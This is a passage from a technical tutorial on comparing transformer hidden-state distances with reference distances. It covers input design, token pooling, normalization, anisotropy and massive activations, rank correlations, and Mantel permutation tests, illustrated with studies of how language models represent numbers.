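$$\frac{K(a,b)}{\sqrt{K(a,a)\,K(b,b)}}$$

Subtracting the result from 1 gives a distance. Word overlap is the obvious alternative explanation for any correlation, so the inputs should include some sentences that have the same structure but different words, and others that use the same words in a different structure.

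### When a few pairs decide the score

A reference distance can also be badly skewed. Suppose a researcher tests a model that squares numbers on 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The squares are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 100, so the four pairs that include 10 have distances from 91 to 100, and the other six have distances from 1 to 9. A layer's distances would correlate with these at 0.998 even if the layer gave 0, 1, 2 and 3 the same hidden state and separated only the 10, perhaps because 10 has two digits.

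A fuller set of inputs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For the numbers 0 to 127, differences between squares reach 16,129, but among the numbers up to 31 they never exceed 961, so a layer could scramble the small numbers while barely lowering its score. Choosing inputs whose squares are roughly evenly spaced, such as 0, 40, 57, 69, 80 and 89, weights the parts of the range more equally. Correlating ranks instead of raw distances also limits the influence of extreme values, though in the example with five numbers, the four pairs that include 10 would still rank highest.

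### Distances between outputs

If the output is a number, the researcher can use the difference between the correct answers as the output distance. But a language model's immediate output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and comparing these distributions shows differences that comparing only the most likely tokens would miss. The comparison also reflects the model's own predictions, including its mistakes.

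A well-known measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is awkward as a reference distance because it depends on the order of the two distributions. If $p$ gives two tokens 50% each and $q$ gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. It becomes infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to a token that $p$ allows. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, prefers the Hellinger distance for these reasons:

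$$d_H(p,q) = \sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p(v)}-\sqrt{q(v)}\right)^2}$$

This is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities. It is the same in both directions, never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, and is 0.46 in the example. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, is also symmetric and finite. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of similarity measures, uses it to compare two models' predictions for the same inputs. The formula works equally well for comparing one model's predictions for two inputs.

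A next-token distribution covers only one step, so two inputs with the same next-token probabilities may still require different continuations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested such cases in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from artificial processes with known rules, so they could compute the belief state for each sequence. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the process's possible states.

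One process repeats two random bits followed by their XOR. An observer who has just seen the first bit can't predict the second, but must remember the first to predict the third. The observer's belief state therefore depends on whether the first bit was 0 or 1, while the next-token probabilities are the same in both cases. On this process, distances between belief states explained 95% of the variance in the transformer's distances, and distances between next-token probabilities explained 31%. On another process, Mess3, both kinds of distance fitted well, so inputs from it couldn't distinguish the two hypotheses.

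Shai and colleagues measured these distances after fitting a linear map from the hidden states to the belief states, rather than between the raw hidden states, which gives belief states an advantage. For the XOR process they also had to join the hidden states of all layers. The result shows that the hidden states contain information about belief states and that next-token probabilities alone don't account for it, but it provides little evidence about how much of any one layer's overall arrangement follows belief states.

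### Numbers or strings: similarity judgments from six models

In text given to a large language model, the digits 911 can be a quantity or a label. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) tested which role shapes the similarity between numbers in six models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1.

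They didn't begin with hidden states. They asked each model to rate the similarity of two numbers from 0 to 1, for every pair of integers from 0 to 999, in both orders. That takes a million prompts per model. They then tried to predict the ratings from two reference distances. One was Levenshtein distance, which takes only the values 0 to 3 on these numbers. The other, which they call log-linear distance, is

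$$d(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\log(x+\epsilon)-\log(y+\epsilon)|}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that allows for zero. For positive numbers this is practically 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so 100 and 200 are 0.5 apart and 500 and 600 are 0.17 apart.

A linear regression on both distances explained 72.6% of the variance in the ratings, averaged over the six models. When absolute difference replaced log-linear distance, the figure fell to 56.7%. Marjieh and colleagues also changed the prompt by wrapping each number in int() or str(), which in programming languages mark a value as an integer or as a string. The table gives the share of variance explained ($R^2$) for each prompt:

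| Prompt | Both distances | Log-linear alone | Levenshtein alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| int() | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| str() | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Levenshtein distance adds about 0.12 to what log-linear distance explains alone, so spelling has an effect, though a smaller one than magnitude. As expected, the int() prompt shifts the balance toward magnitude and the str() prompt shifts it toward spelling. Spelling still has some influence with int(), and magnitude still explains more than spelling with str().

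The range was meant to prevent tokenization from affecting the results. Marjieh and colleagues state that each number up to 999 is a single token in all six models, in which case a model must have learned from text which digits a token stands for. Mixtral may be an exception, since Cacioli found that Mistral 7B, from the same company, splits numbers into digits.

They repeated the ratings for three models with the numbers written in base 4 and base 8. For Llama 3.1 70B, log-linear distance alone explained 78% of the variance in base 10 and 34% in base 4, while Levenshtein distance explained 11% and 37%. For GPT-4o, the share explained by log-linear distance fell from 43% to 30%, and the share explained by Levenshtein distance rose from 36% to 43%. Models seem to rely more on the string when the notation is unfamiliar. But numbers are also longer in base 4 (999 becomes 33213), which gives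 Levenshtein distance more values with which to fit the ratings, so unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation.

Finally, they gave Llama 3.1 8B the rating prompt with two numbers in it, took the hidden state at the last token before the answer, and trained linear probes to predict the distance between the numbers, with one probe for each reference distance. They trained each probe on 9,500 pairs, chose layer 25, and evaluated the probes on all pairs of numbers below 500. The log-linear probe's predictions correlated at 0.917 with the true log-linear distance. The Levenshtein probe's predictions correlated at 0.650 with the true Levenshtein distance and at 0.527 with the log-linear distance.

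Levenshtein distance and log-linear distance correlate at only 0.266 on these numbers. If the Levenshtein probe had picked up magnitude only through that overlap, it would correlate with log-linear distance at about $0.650 \times 0.266 \approx 0.17$. The actual correlation is 0.527, which suggests that the two kinds of information are hard to separate with a linear probe at this layer.

These probes predict the distance between two numbers from a single hidden state for the pair. In a correlation of distances, by contrast, each number has its own hidden state, and the researcher measures how far apart two of them lie. The model's task was to judge how similar the numbers were, so it would help to compute something like a distance and store it in the pair's hidden state. A probe can find such a stored result even if the hidden states of the individual numbers are not arranged by magnitude.

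*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) does compare vectors for individual numbers. Opitz and Michail tested 24 embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, on 50 random integers and 50 random decimals between −1000 and 1000. For 19 models, similarity between vectors followed string distance more closely than numerical distance. They measured numerical distance as absolute difference, the version that fitted worse in Marjieh and colleagues' earlier study, so their comparison may understate the role of magnitude.

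The choice of inputs also affected the outcome. For the model all-mpnet-base-v2, numerical distance had a higher rank correlation than character-edit distance on pairs of decimals (0.41 against 0.32), but a lower one on pairs of integers (0.36 against 0.42).

### Designing inputs on which the hypotheses disagree

Marjieh and colleagues also wrote a test in which numerical distance and the number of differing digits lead to different answers. For example, a model must choose between test tubes with a compound at 685 and 791 parts per million when the target is 785. The second is much closer in value, but 685 differs from 785 in only one digit. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such three-digit problems and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates were 47% and 0.4%.

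Vision researchers use the term "controversial stimuli" for inputs on which two models disagree. Any human response to such an input counts against at least one of the models (*Controversial stimuli*, 2019). In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to whole sets of distances. They compared six neural networks with the same architecture but different training to find which best predicted how different two faces look to people.

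Neither random faces nor a set in which the differences between faces were evenly spaced from none to the maximum showed which of six networks best predicted people's judgments. People judged the evenly spaced set very consistently, but all six networks predicted those judgments almost as well as possible. On faces optimized to make the networks disagree, one network was significantly better than the other five, and a second optimized set gave the same result.

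Their method chooses the inputs that maximize

$$U = \sum_m p(m)\, f\!\left(\psi_{m,m} - \max_{m' \neq m} \psi_{m,m'}\right)$$

Here $p(m)$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $m$, and $\psi_{m,m'}$ is the correlation that hypothesis $m'$ would achieve if $m$ were true. The function $f$ penalizes cases where a wrong hypothesis scores close to or above the true one. With fixed reference distances and no noise, $\psi_{m,m}$ is 1, and the formula amounts to lowering each hypothesis's correlation with its closest rival. Golan and colleagues caution that scores on such a set should be used to compare hypotheses, not as absolute benchmarks, because the inputs are deliberately unusual.

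Simpler methods are often enough. If the researcher can vary properties independently, crossing them works well. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* describes 256 images that vary in contrast, colour, spatial frequency and orientation, and the correlations between the four reference distances are below 0.01 in absolute value. An artificial language gives similar control over text. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) uses toy languages with a known meaning class and next token for each context, so researchers can compare hidden representations with either.

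With natural inputs, researchers can search for a set on which the reference distances are only weakly correlated. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* searched through random sets of scene categories, rejecting the first 10,000 and then taking the next one whose three reference distances were less correlated than in any earlier set. Shafer-Skelton, Brady and Serences (2026), in *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model*, started with 300 photographs on which two rival distances correlated at 0.7. They then replaced each photograph with whichever of 1,000 random candidates gave the lowest correlation.

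For hidden states in a transformer, the procedure is cheap because most of it doesn't require running the model:

1. List the properties that could plausibly arrange the hidden states, and choose a distance for each. Include dull ones such as string length, number of tokens and word frequency, as well as the correct answer.
2. Compute every distance on the planned inputs and correlate each list with every other. Check that each distance varies and that a few extreme pairs don't dominate it.
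3. Where two rivals correlate strongly, look for pairs on which they disagree, add those inputs, and compute the correlations again.
4. If two rivals still can't be separated, change the task, regress one of them out, or accept that the result will apply to both.

If a layer matches one reference distance perfectly, its score for the other equals the correlation between the two reference distances, as with the 0.32 for the four binary numbers. Step 2 therefore also shows how large a gap between the two scores the analysis could find. Sometimes a wider range of inputs can widen that gap. In the multiplication task, the correlation between distances based on the operands and distances based on their squares was 0.91. If the task also allows negative numbers, −5 and 5 are 10 apart but have the same square, and over the range from −127 to 127 the correlation drops to about 0.37.

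## Turning hidden states into distances

A model with 32 layers turns a ten-token input into 320 hidden states, but the distance matrix for one layer needs a single vector per input. The researcher therefore has to choose which token positions to use, where in the layer to read them, and how to measure the distance between two vectors. Different choices can give the same layer very different scores.

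### Which positions to read

Maltoni and Ferrara concatenated the hidden states of all positions. This discards nothing, but it requires inputs with the same number of tokens. In a decoder, it also gives early tokens more weight, because a change to the first of ten tokens can alter all ten hidden states, while a change to the last can alter only one. Inputs that differ early therefore tend to be further apart, whatever the task.

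Averaging over positions allows inputs of different lengths, but it loses information about individual tokens. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each hidden state into four parts, which make the loss easy to see:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $h_{c,t}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ of input $c$, and $\mu$ is the average over all inputs and positions. The positional part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the difference between position $t$'s average and $\mu$, the context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the difference between the input's average and $\mu$, and $\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$ is the remainder. For inputs of equal length $T$, the average over positions is exactly $\mu + \mathrm{ctx}_c$. The squared distance between two joined vectors works out as

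$$T\,\lVert \mathrm{ctx}_c-\mathrm{ctx}_{c'}\rVert^2 + \sum_t \lVert \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}-\mathrm{resid}_{c',t}\rVert^2$$

Averaging keeps only the first term. Song and Zhong found that the remainder is not negligible and contains information about specific tokens. For strings of digits, where the answer depends on which digit is in each position, the average may lose much of the information needed to determine it.

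The positional part cancels out when the researcher compares hidden states at the same position. If one input ends at position 5 and another at position 9, the difference between their last tokens' hidden states also includes the difference between two positional parts. In GPT-2 the positional part is large, at 0.84 times the size of the hidden states after subtracting $\mu$, averaged over layers. In Llama 2 it is between 0.07 and 0.21, depending on the text. Longer numbers end later, so in a model like GPT-2 the last token's hidden state could appear to vary with the number's magnitude when it only varies with position.

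The researcher can avoid the problem by using a fixed template that puts the token of interest at the same position in every input. Otherwise, they can subtract each position's average hidden state, estimated from many other texts. Neighbouring positions have similar averages in language models, but not necessarily in models of arithmetic. In a four-layer transformer that Song and Zhong trained on addition, the averages changed abruptly between some neighbouring positions, so each position needs its own estimate.

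In a decoder, only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole input. It also reflects the last token itself, so two inputs that end in the same digit may have similar hidden states for that reason alone. Ending every input with the same symbol, such as an equals sign, removes this influence. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) read only the token from which the model makes its prediction, which in a language model is the one just before the predicted token. An answer with several digits has one such position for each digit. Satariyan and colleagues found carries at the space before an answer digit, and these would be easy to miss at the equals sign or in an average over the whole text.

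The same sentences can look nearly identical or clearly different depending on which of a model's vectors are compared. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba, a non-transformer language model that carries a running state from token to token. For ten unrelated sentences, the average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) was 0.9999 between final states and 0.453 between averages of the token outputs.

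Researchers should make this choice before looking at the scores because it matters so much. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) repeated its RSA for every layer and every pooling method (way of combining tokens), and reported only the best setting for each model. The best score shows how closely a model can match a brain region, but it is biased upward because it was selected from many. Changing the pooling method between layers would also make the layers in a layer profile impossible to compare.

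### Where in the layer to read

Many models rescale the copy of the hidden state that feeds each step with RMS normalization, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

If two hidden states point in the same direction but have lengths 10 and 1,000, they are 990 apart in the residual stream. After normalization they are identical, so the next step receives the same input from both. The gains can also shrink a coordinate that dominates the raw distances. Distances after normalization therefore better reflect what the next step can use, while raw distances better reflect what has accumulated in the residual stream.

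Software can return a mix of normalized and unnormalized hidden states. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, GPT-2's last hidden state is taken after the final normalization, and the earlier ones are taken without it. A sudden change at the end of a layer-by-layer profile may be due to this difference alone.

We can also compare the output of a single attention or feed-forward step before the layer adds it to the residual stream. This separates what the step contributes from what the hidden state already contained. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the contributions of a single layer in Llama cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. These contributions may be short-lived, because the next layer sometimes adds a vector that points partly the opposite way, so a high correlation for one step's output doesn't show that the property remains in the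 residual stream.

### What each distance ignores

These are the usual distances between two hidden states $x$ and $y$. In the formulas, $\bar{x}$ is the average of $x$'s coordinates, $s_i$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $i$ over all inputs, and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates.

| Distance | Formula | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$ | Shifting or rotating all states together |
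| L1 (Manhattan) | $\sum_i \lvert x_i-y_i\rvert$ | Shifting all states together |
| Cosine | $1-\dfrac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$ | Rotating all states together; changing any state's length |
| Correlation | Cosine distance between $x-\bar{x}$ and $y-\bar{y}$ | Changing any state's length; adding one number to all its coordinates |
| Standardized Euclidean | $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2/s_i^2}$ | Shifting all states together; rescaling any coordinate |
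| Whitened (Mahalanobis) | $\sqrt{(x-y)^\top S^{-1}(x-y)}$ | Shifting all states together; any invertible linear change |

Recent studies use different distance measures. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses cosine similarity at every layer of several language models, while the brain study uses correlation distance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines RSA to allow either. In practice, the two are often interchangeable. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn text into vectors. The rank correlations of cosine and correlation similarity with human labels never differed by more than 0.0002.

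Cosine and Euclidean distance can give different results, particularly for quantities. If a layer places numbers along a single direction from the origin, their vectors differ only in length, so every cosine distance is zero, however closely the Euclidean distances track the differences between the numbers. The two distances rank pairs identically only if all the vectors have the same length.

Whitening fails in a different way when there are more coordinates than inputs. If the researcher estimates the covariance matrix $S$ from the same inputs and inverts it only in the directions where they vary, all the distances normally become equal. The binary task has 128 inputs with 960 coordinates each, so whitening would give 8,128 identical distances, which is the problem Kornblith and colleagues warned of. Whitening therefore needs a covariance matrix estimated from a much larger sample, or one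 adjusted to keep the variance well above zero in every direction.

### Narrow cones and very large coordinates

If hidden states pointed in all directions equally, two random ones would have a cosine similarity near 0. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that the average cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and nearly 1 in the last layer. The hidden states occupy a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy.

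Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting each layer's average similarity. That makes averages comparable between layers, but subtracting the same number from every entry of a distance matrix doesn't change its correlations. Jiang and colleagues instead subtract the average hidden state before computing cosines, which does change the entries relative to one another. Neither correction affects correlations computed from Euclidean distances.

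When all cosines are close to 1, the differences between them can also be too small to measure. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared cosine distance matrices from twelve models. The matrix from Gemma-3 1B base, a very anisotropic model, correlated with the other eleven at only 0.17 to 0.25. The study attributes this to noise in the matrix rather than to an unusual representation of emotion.

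A few coordinates often cause most of the cone effect. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine similarity into one contribution per coordinate. A single coordinate out of 768 contributed 76% of the total in GPT-2's last layer, and one contributed more than 99% in layer 11 of XLNet. They called such coordinates "rogue dimensions".

A large coordinate with the same value in every hidden state would raise all the similarities without affecting which pairs are closest. So Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the top coordinates and checked how much of the variance in the original distances the remaining ones explained:

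| Layer | Euclidean, one removed | Euclidean, three removed | Cosine, one removed | Cosine, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 9 | 99% | 0.2% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 91% | 33% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 43% | 43% | 5% | 5% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 99% | 99% | 21% | 21% |

Neither Euclidean nor cosine distance is safer in general, because a few coordinates can dominate either one. Three coordinates determine practically all the variation in Euclidean distance at layer 9 of GPT-2, while a single coordinate dominates cosine at layer 12 of BERT but hardly affects Euclidean distance there.

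The sample included tokens from all positions, which probably explains part of the GPT-2 result. In most of GPT-2's layers, the first tokens of different inputs have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. If first tokens have extreme values in a few coordinates, the small share of pairs that contain exactly one first token can account for most of the variance. The problem may be milder for a researcher who doesn't use the first token's hidden state.

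### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later found the same kind of extreme value in much larger models. One hidden state in LLaMA2-7B had a median magnitude of 0.2 but contained a value of 2,622. In this model, such values occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30, so distances that include them can jump near the first and last layers. In some models they also occur at words such as "and" and "of", and in LLaMA2-70B they occur at some numbers in dates and years.

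The largest values are "almost constant" only relative to their size. Over 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so two such values typically differ by about 200. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have a standard deviation of about 0.5, in line with those Sun and colleagues list, together they contribute a distance of about 45. One coordinate would still account for most of the Euclidean distance between two first tokens.

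Averaging over positions carries the problem into the vector for the whole input. A value of 2,600 in one coordinate at the first token adds 260 to that coordinate's average over a ten-token input and 130 over a twenty-token input, so the two averages differ by 130 because of length alone. Leaving the first token out of the average removes this effect, though a full stop or line break can reintroduce it.

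Large language models still produce these values. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as pervasive and traces them to a single input coordinate of one feed-forward step. Once that coordinate passes a certain value, the step's output contains massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the affected token's hidden state then keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. This model has no special start token, so the affected token is probably the first token of the researcher's own text. Giving the model only a number and reading that number's hidden state could therefore be a serious mistake.

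Large coordinates and narrow cones don't always occur together. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine between random hidden states and the number of directions needed to explain 98% of the variance. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both had an average cosine of 0.99, but Qwen3-8B needed two directions at the layer they examined and OPT-6.7B needed 3,477.

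The number of directions matters more for Euclidean distance, because a direction's share of the total variance is also its share of the average squared distance. In Qwen3-8B, two directions account for 98% of the average squared distance. Probes trained on those two directions identified a text's language no better than chance, while probes trained on all the remaining directions were 96% to 99% accurate. A correlation of Euclidean distances at this layer could therefore miss a property that probes can recover almost perfectly from the hidden states.

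### How one coordinate can reverse the order

A small example shows how this happens and why the usual corrections don't always help. Suppose a layer represents each of four numbers with three coordinates. The first two vary with the number's value, and the third is large and varies with something else.

| Number | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 300 |
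| 11 | 1 | 4 | 340 |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 310 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 350 |

By value, 10 is closer to 11 than to 14. On the first two coordinates alone the hidden states agree, with Euclidean distances of 1.41 and 5.66. With all three coordinates, the result depends on the measure:

| Distance | 10 to 11 | 10 to 14 | Closer to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 40.02 | 11.49 | 14 |
| L1 | 42 | 18 | 14 |
| Cosine | 0.00002 | 0.00017 | 11 |
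| Cosine after subtracting the average state | 1.96 | 0.04 | 14 |
| Standardized Euclidean | 2.06 | 2.79 | 11 |

The three standard deviations are 2.06, 2.06 and 20.6. Dividing by them reduces the difference of 40 in the third coordinate to 1.94, and the distance from 10 to 11 becomes

$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{1}{2.06}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{1}{2.06}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{40}{20.6}\right)^2} \approx 2.06$$

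Over all six pairs, standardizing raises the correlation with value distance from −0.27 to 0.87.

Plain cosine distance also gets the order right, because the third coordinate is so far from zero that changes in it mostly affect the vectors' lengths. But the two distances are tiny, and in 16-bit arithmetic (float16) both similarities would round to 1. Subtracting the average state widens the cone but makes the result worse, because the third coordinate then determines the directions. Timkey and van Schijndel found something similar in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates still dominated cosine similarity after they subtracted the average.

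Timkey and van Schijndel compared each layer's cosine similarities with people's ratings of how similar 4,577 pairs of words are. Standardizing the hidden states beforehand improved the agreement in every layer of the four models except BERT's early layers. The last layers then did about as well as the middle layers or better, so their apparent decline came from a few coordinates rather than a loss of information about meaning. The decline in syntax scores that Chrupała and Alishahi found in BERT's last layers could have a similar cause, but confirming this would require repeating their analysis with standardized states.

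L1 distance and rank-based measures are a milder remedy. They limit the influence of one large coordinate when there are hundreds of ordinary ones to outweigh it, unlike in the three-coordinate example. In Parupudi's study, on the nine models with the most concentrated variance, comparing the ranks of coordinates raised the correlation with human labels by 0.053 over cosine, and L1 distance raised it by 0.028. On the other ten models, no alternative helped noticeably.

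### Whether to remove large coordinates

The model may depend on the large coordinates that all these corrections treat as a nuisance. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on newer models, with mixed results. On one set of texts, Llama 3.2 3B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7 to more than 18,000. Gemma-3 12B and Phi-4 hardly changed, and OLMo-2 7B had no massive activations to remove.

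Setting the massive activations to zero is the wrong test of whether they can be removed from a distance, because a distance depends only on how a coordinate differs between inputs, not on its overall level. Both teams also replaced the massive activations with their average values, which removes the differences and keeps the level. LLaMA2-7B's accuracy stayed at 69%, and the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B did not change. These models depend on the large values but make little use of how they vary from input to input, so a distance that discounts that variation loses little that the model uses.

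The argument doesn't extend to every large coordinate. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) masked single coordinates of Gemma-2-2b-it, and in the worst case accuracy on abstract algebra questions fell by 26%. It also found coordinates that are consistently active for biology questions and so distinguish between inputs. Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from each model. In models where a few coordinates had dominated, the correlation between cosine similarity and human labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42 on average, but in the other models it fell by 0.014, because their leading directions carried useful information.

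Standardizing is also a choice, since it gives every coordinate the same weight, including those that are mostly noise. If a result depends on a large coordinate, the researcher can replace that coordinate with its average over the inputs, run the rest of the model, and see whether the output changes.

### Reporting several distances

Once the hidden states are on disk, a second or third distance matrix takes almost no extra compute. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compares vectors mainly by rank correlation, because cosine similarity is sensitive to outliers, but reports cosine similarity too. As with pooling, naming the main distance in advance prevents the researcher from picking whichever gives the highest score. Holmström and colleagues recommend publishing any such score with the average cosine between random hidden states and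 the number of directions that hold most of the variance.

When different distances give different results, the pattern of differences suggests what to check. If the correlation appears with standardized but not with plain Euclidean distance, a few high-variance coordinates are probably obscuring it, and the researcher can check whether those coordinates vary with position, punctuation or the number of digits. If it appears with Euclidean but not with cosine distance, the layer may encode the property in the length of the vectors. If it appears at the answer position but disappears in the average over positions, the information may be local to the answer position.

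Holmström and colleagues compared scores for how far a model shares its representations between languages. A score that keeps only the directions with the most variance gave 0.03 both to XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and to OPT-6.7B, which trained almost entirely on English. A score based on nearest neighbours in the full hidden state gave XGLM 0.44 and OPT 0.15. The scores disagree because XGLM spreads its shared representations over more than a thousand directions, and the first score can only detect sharing concentrated in a few.

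## Computing the correlation and judging its size

For each layer, the researcher now has a list of distances between hidden states and a list of reference distances for the same pairs. Correlating the two lists takes one line of code. It is harder to judge whether a correlation of 0.3 is large, because that depends on how many items the pairs came from and on the shape in which the layer arranges those items.

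### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Spearman's is Pearson's computed on ranks, so any relation that rises steadily scores 1, however curved it is. Kendall's compares every two entries and checks whether both lists put them in the same order. With $C$ agreements and $D$ disagreements among $P$ distances, its simplest version is

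$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{P(P-1)/2}$$

A gentle curve in the relationship between the two distances lowers Pearson's coefficient only slightly. Suppose a layer has one coordinate per threshold, and the number $n$ is represented by setting the first $n$ coordinates to 1 and the rest to 0. The Euclidean distance between the hidden states for two numbers is then the square root of the difference between the numbers. Spearman's coefficient between this distance and the difference is 1, and Pearson's is about 0.97.

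Extreme pairs matter much more. In the earlier example with the squares of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, a layer that gives the first four numbers the same hidden state has a Pearson correlation of 0.998. Spearman's coefficient is 0.85 and Kendall's $\tau_a$ is 0.53, which better reflects how little the layer distinguishes between the numbers.

Even 0.85 overstates the agreement, because six of the layer's ten distances are tied at zero. The usual Spearman formula gives tied entries their average rank and divides by the smaller spread that results, which favours lists with many ties. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) recommends a version called $\rho_a$, the average Spearman coefficient over all ways of breaking the ties at random. Here $\rho_a$ is 0.73. Token distance has only seven possible values in the binary task, so a researcher who compares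 its rank correlation with that of value distance should use $\rho_a$ or $\tau_a$. With 8,128 distances, $\tau_a$ needs 33 million comparisons, and $\rho_a$ is much faster.

### Why 8,128 pairs are not 8,128 observations

Most software prints a p-value next to a correlation, which is the probability of a correlation at least this large if the two lists were unrelated. The standard formula assumes that the entries are independent. If 8,128 distances were independent, a correlation of only 0.022 would pass the usual 5% threshold.

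But the distances come from 128 items, and each item takes part in 127 pairs, so one unusual hidden state changes 127 distances at once. In the example with five numbers, the standard formula treats the ten distances as ten independent observations and gives the correlation of 0.998 a p-value below one in a billion. Yet the layer only separates one number from the other four. If that number were chosen at random, it would be 10 one time in five, so the p-value should be 0.2.

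### The permutation test

The test that gives 0.2 goes back to Nathan Mantel, who introduced it in 1967 to look for clusters of cancer cases in space and time. It shuffles items instead of pairs:

1. Correlate the two distance matrices.
2. Put the items of one matrix in a random order, moving each item's row and column together.
3. Correlate again, and repeat this for $K$ random orders.
4. Count how many shuffled correlations are at least as large as the real one, and compute

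$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{K+1}$$

Each shuffled matrix is still a valid distance matrix with the same entries, and an unusual item keeps all its unusual distances. Only the match between the two sets of items changes. The added 1, also used in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, counts the real order as one of the possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value with 9,999 shuffles is 0.0001.

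With very few items, the number of possible orders limits how small the p-value can be. Four items have 24 orders, so the p-value can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.042. Symmetry can raise this minimum. Reversing the numbers 0 to 3 leaves their value distances unchanged, so even the layer that places them perfectly on a line has a p-value of 2/24, or about 0.083. For the layer with the hidden states on a square, eight orders leave the token distances unchanged, so even a correlation of 1 has a p-value of 8/24, or 1/3. The four-number example is useful for learning the arithmetic but is too small to provide statistical evidence.

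### When shuffling gives false positives

Shuffling assumes that every order of the items would be equally plausible if the two sides were unrelated. This is often untrue in ecology. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of unrelated quantities that each varied smoothly across a map, and sampled both at the same 50 sites. A test at the 5% level should have found a relation in 5% of cases, but it did so in 25% to 40% when the quantities varied most smoothly. Collecting more data made the problem worse, with the rate reaching 55% at 200 sites.

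Shuffling can make an ordinary coincidence look exceptional when nearby sites have similar values of both quantities but neither quantity affects the other. Shuffling one quantity breaks its link with the other, but it also destroys its smoothness, so the shuffled correlations vary less than correlations between two smooth, unrelated quantities would.

The partial Mantel test was meant to solve this by computing the partial correlation between two distance matrices after removing the linear effect of a third, such as geographical distance, and then shuffling as before. Guillot and Rousset found that it helped when the only spatial structure was a linear trend. Otherwise the error rate hardly improved, because a linear adjustment doesn't remove most of the smooth variation. In a simulation with the real elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon, the partial test still gave 27.5% false positives.

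A number line is a one-dimensional map, so the same problem can arise with hidden states. The simple Mantel test is suitable for checking whether hidden states vary with value at all, since value is then the position on the map. It is not suitable for checking whether they also vary with something else that changes smoothly along the number line, such as how often each number appears in text. Controlling for value with a partial Mantel test would probably not help much.

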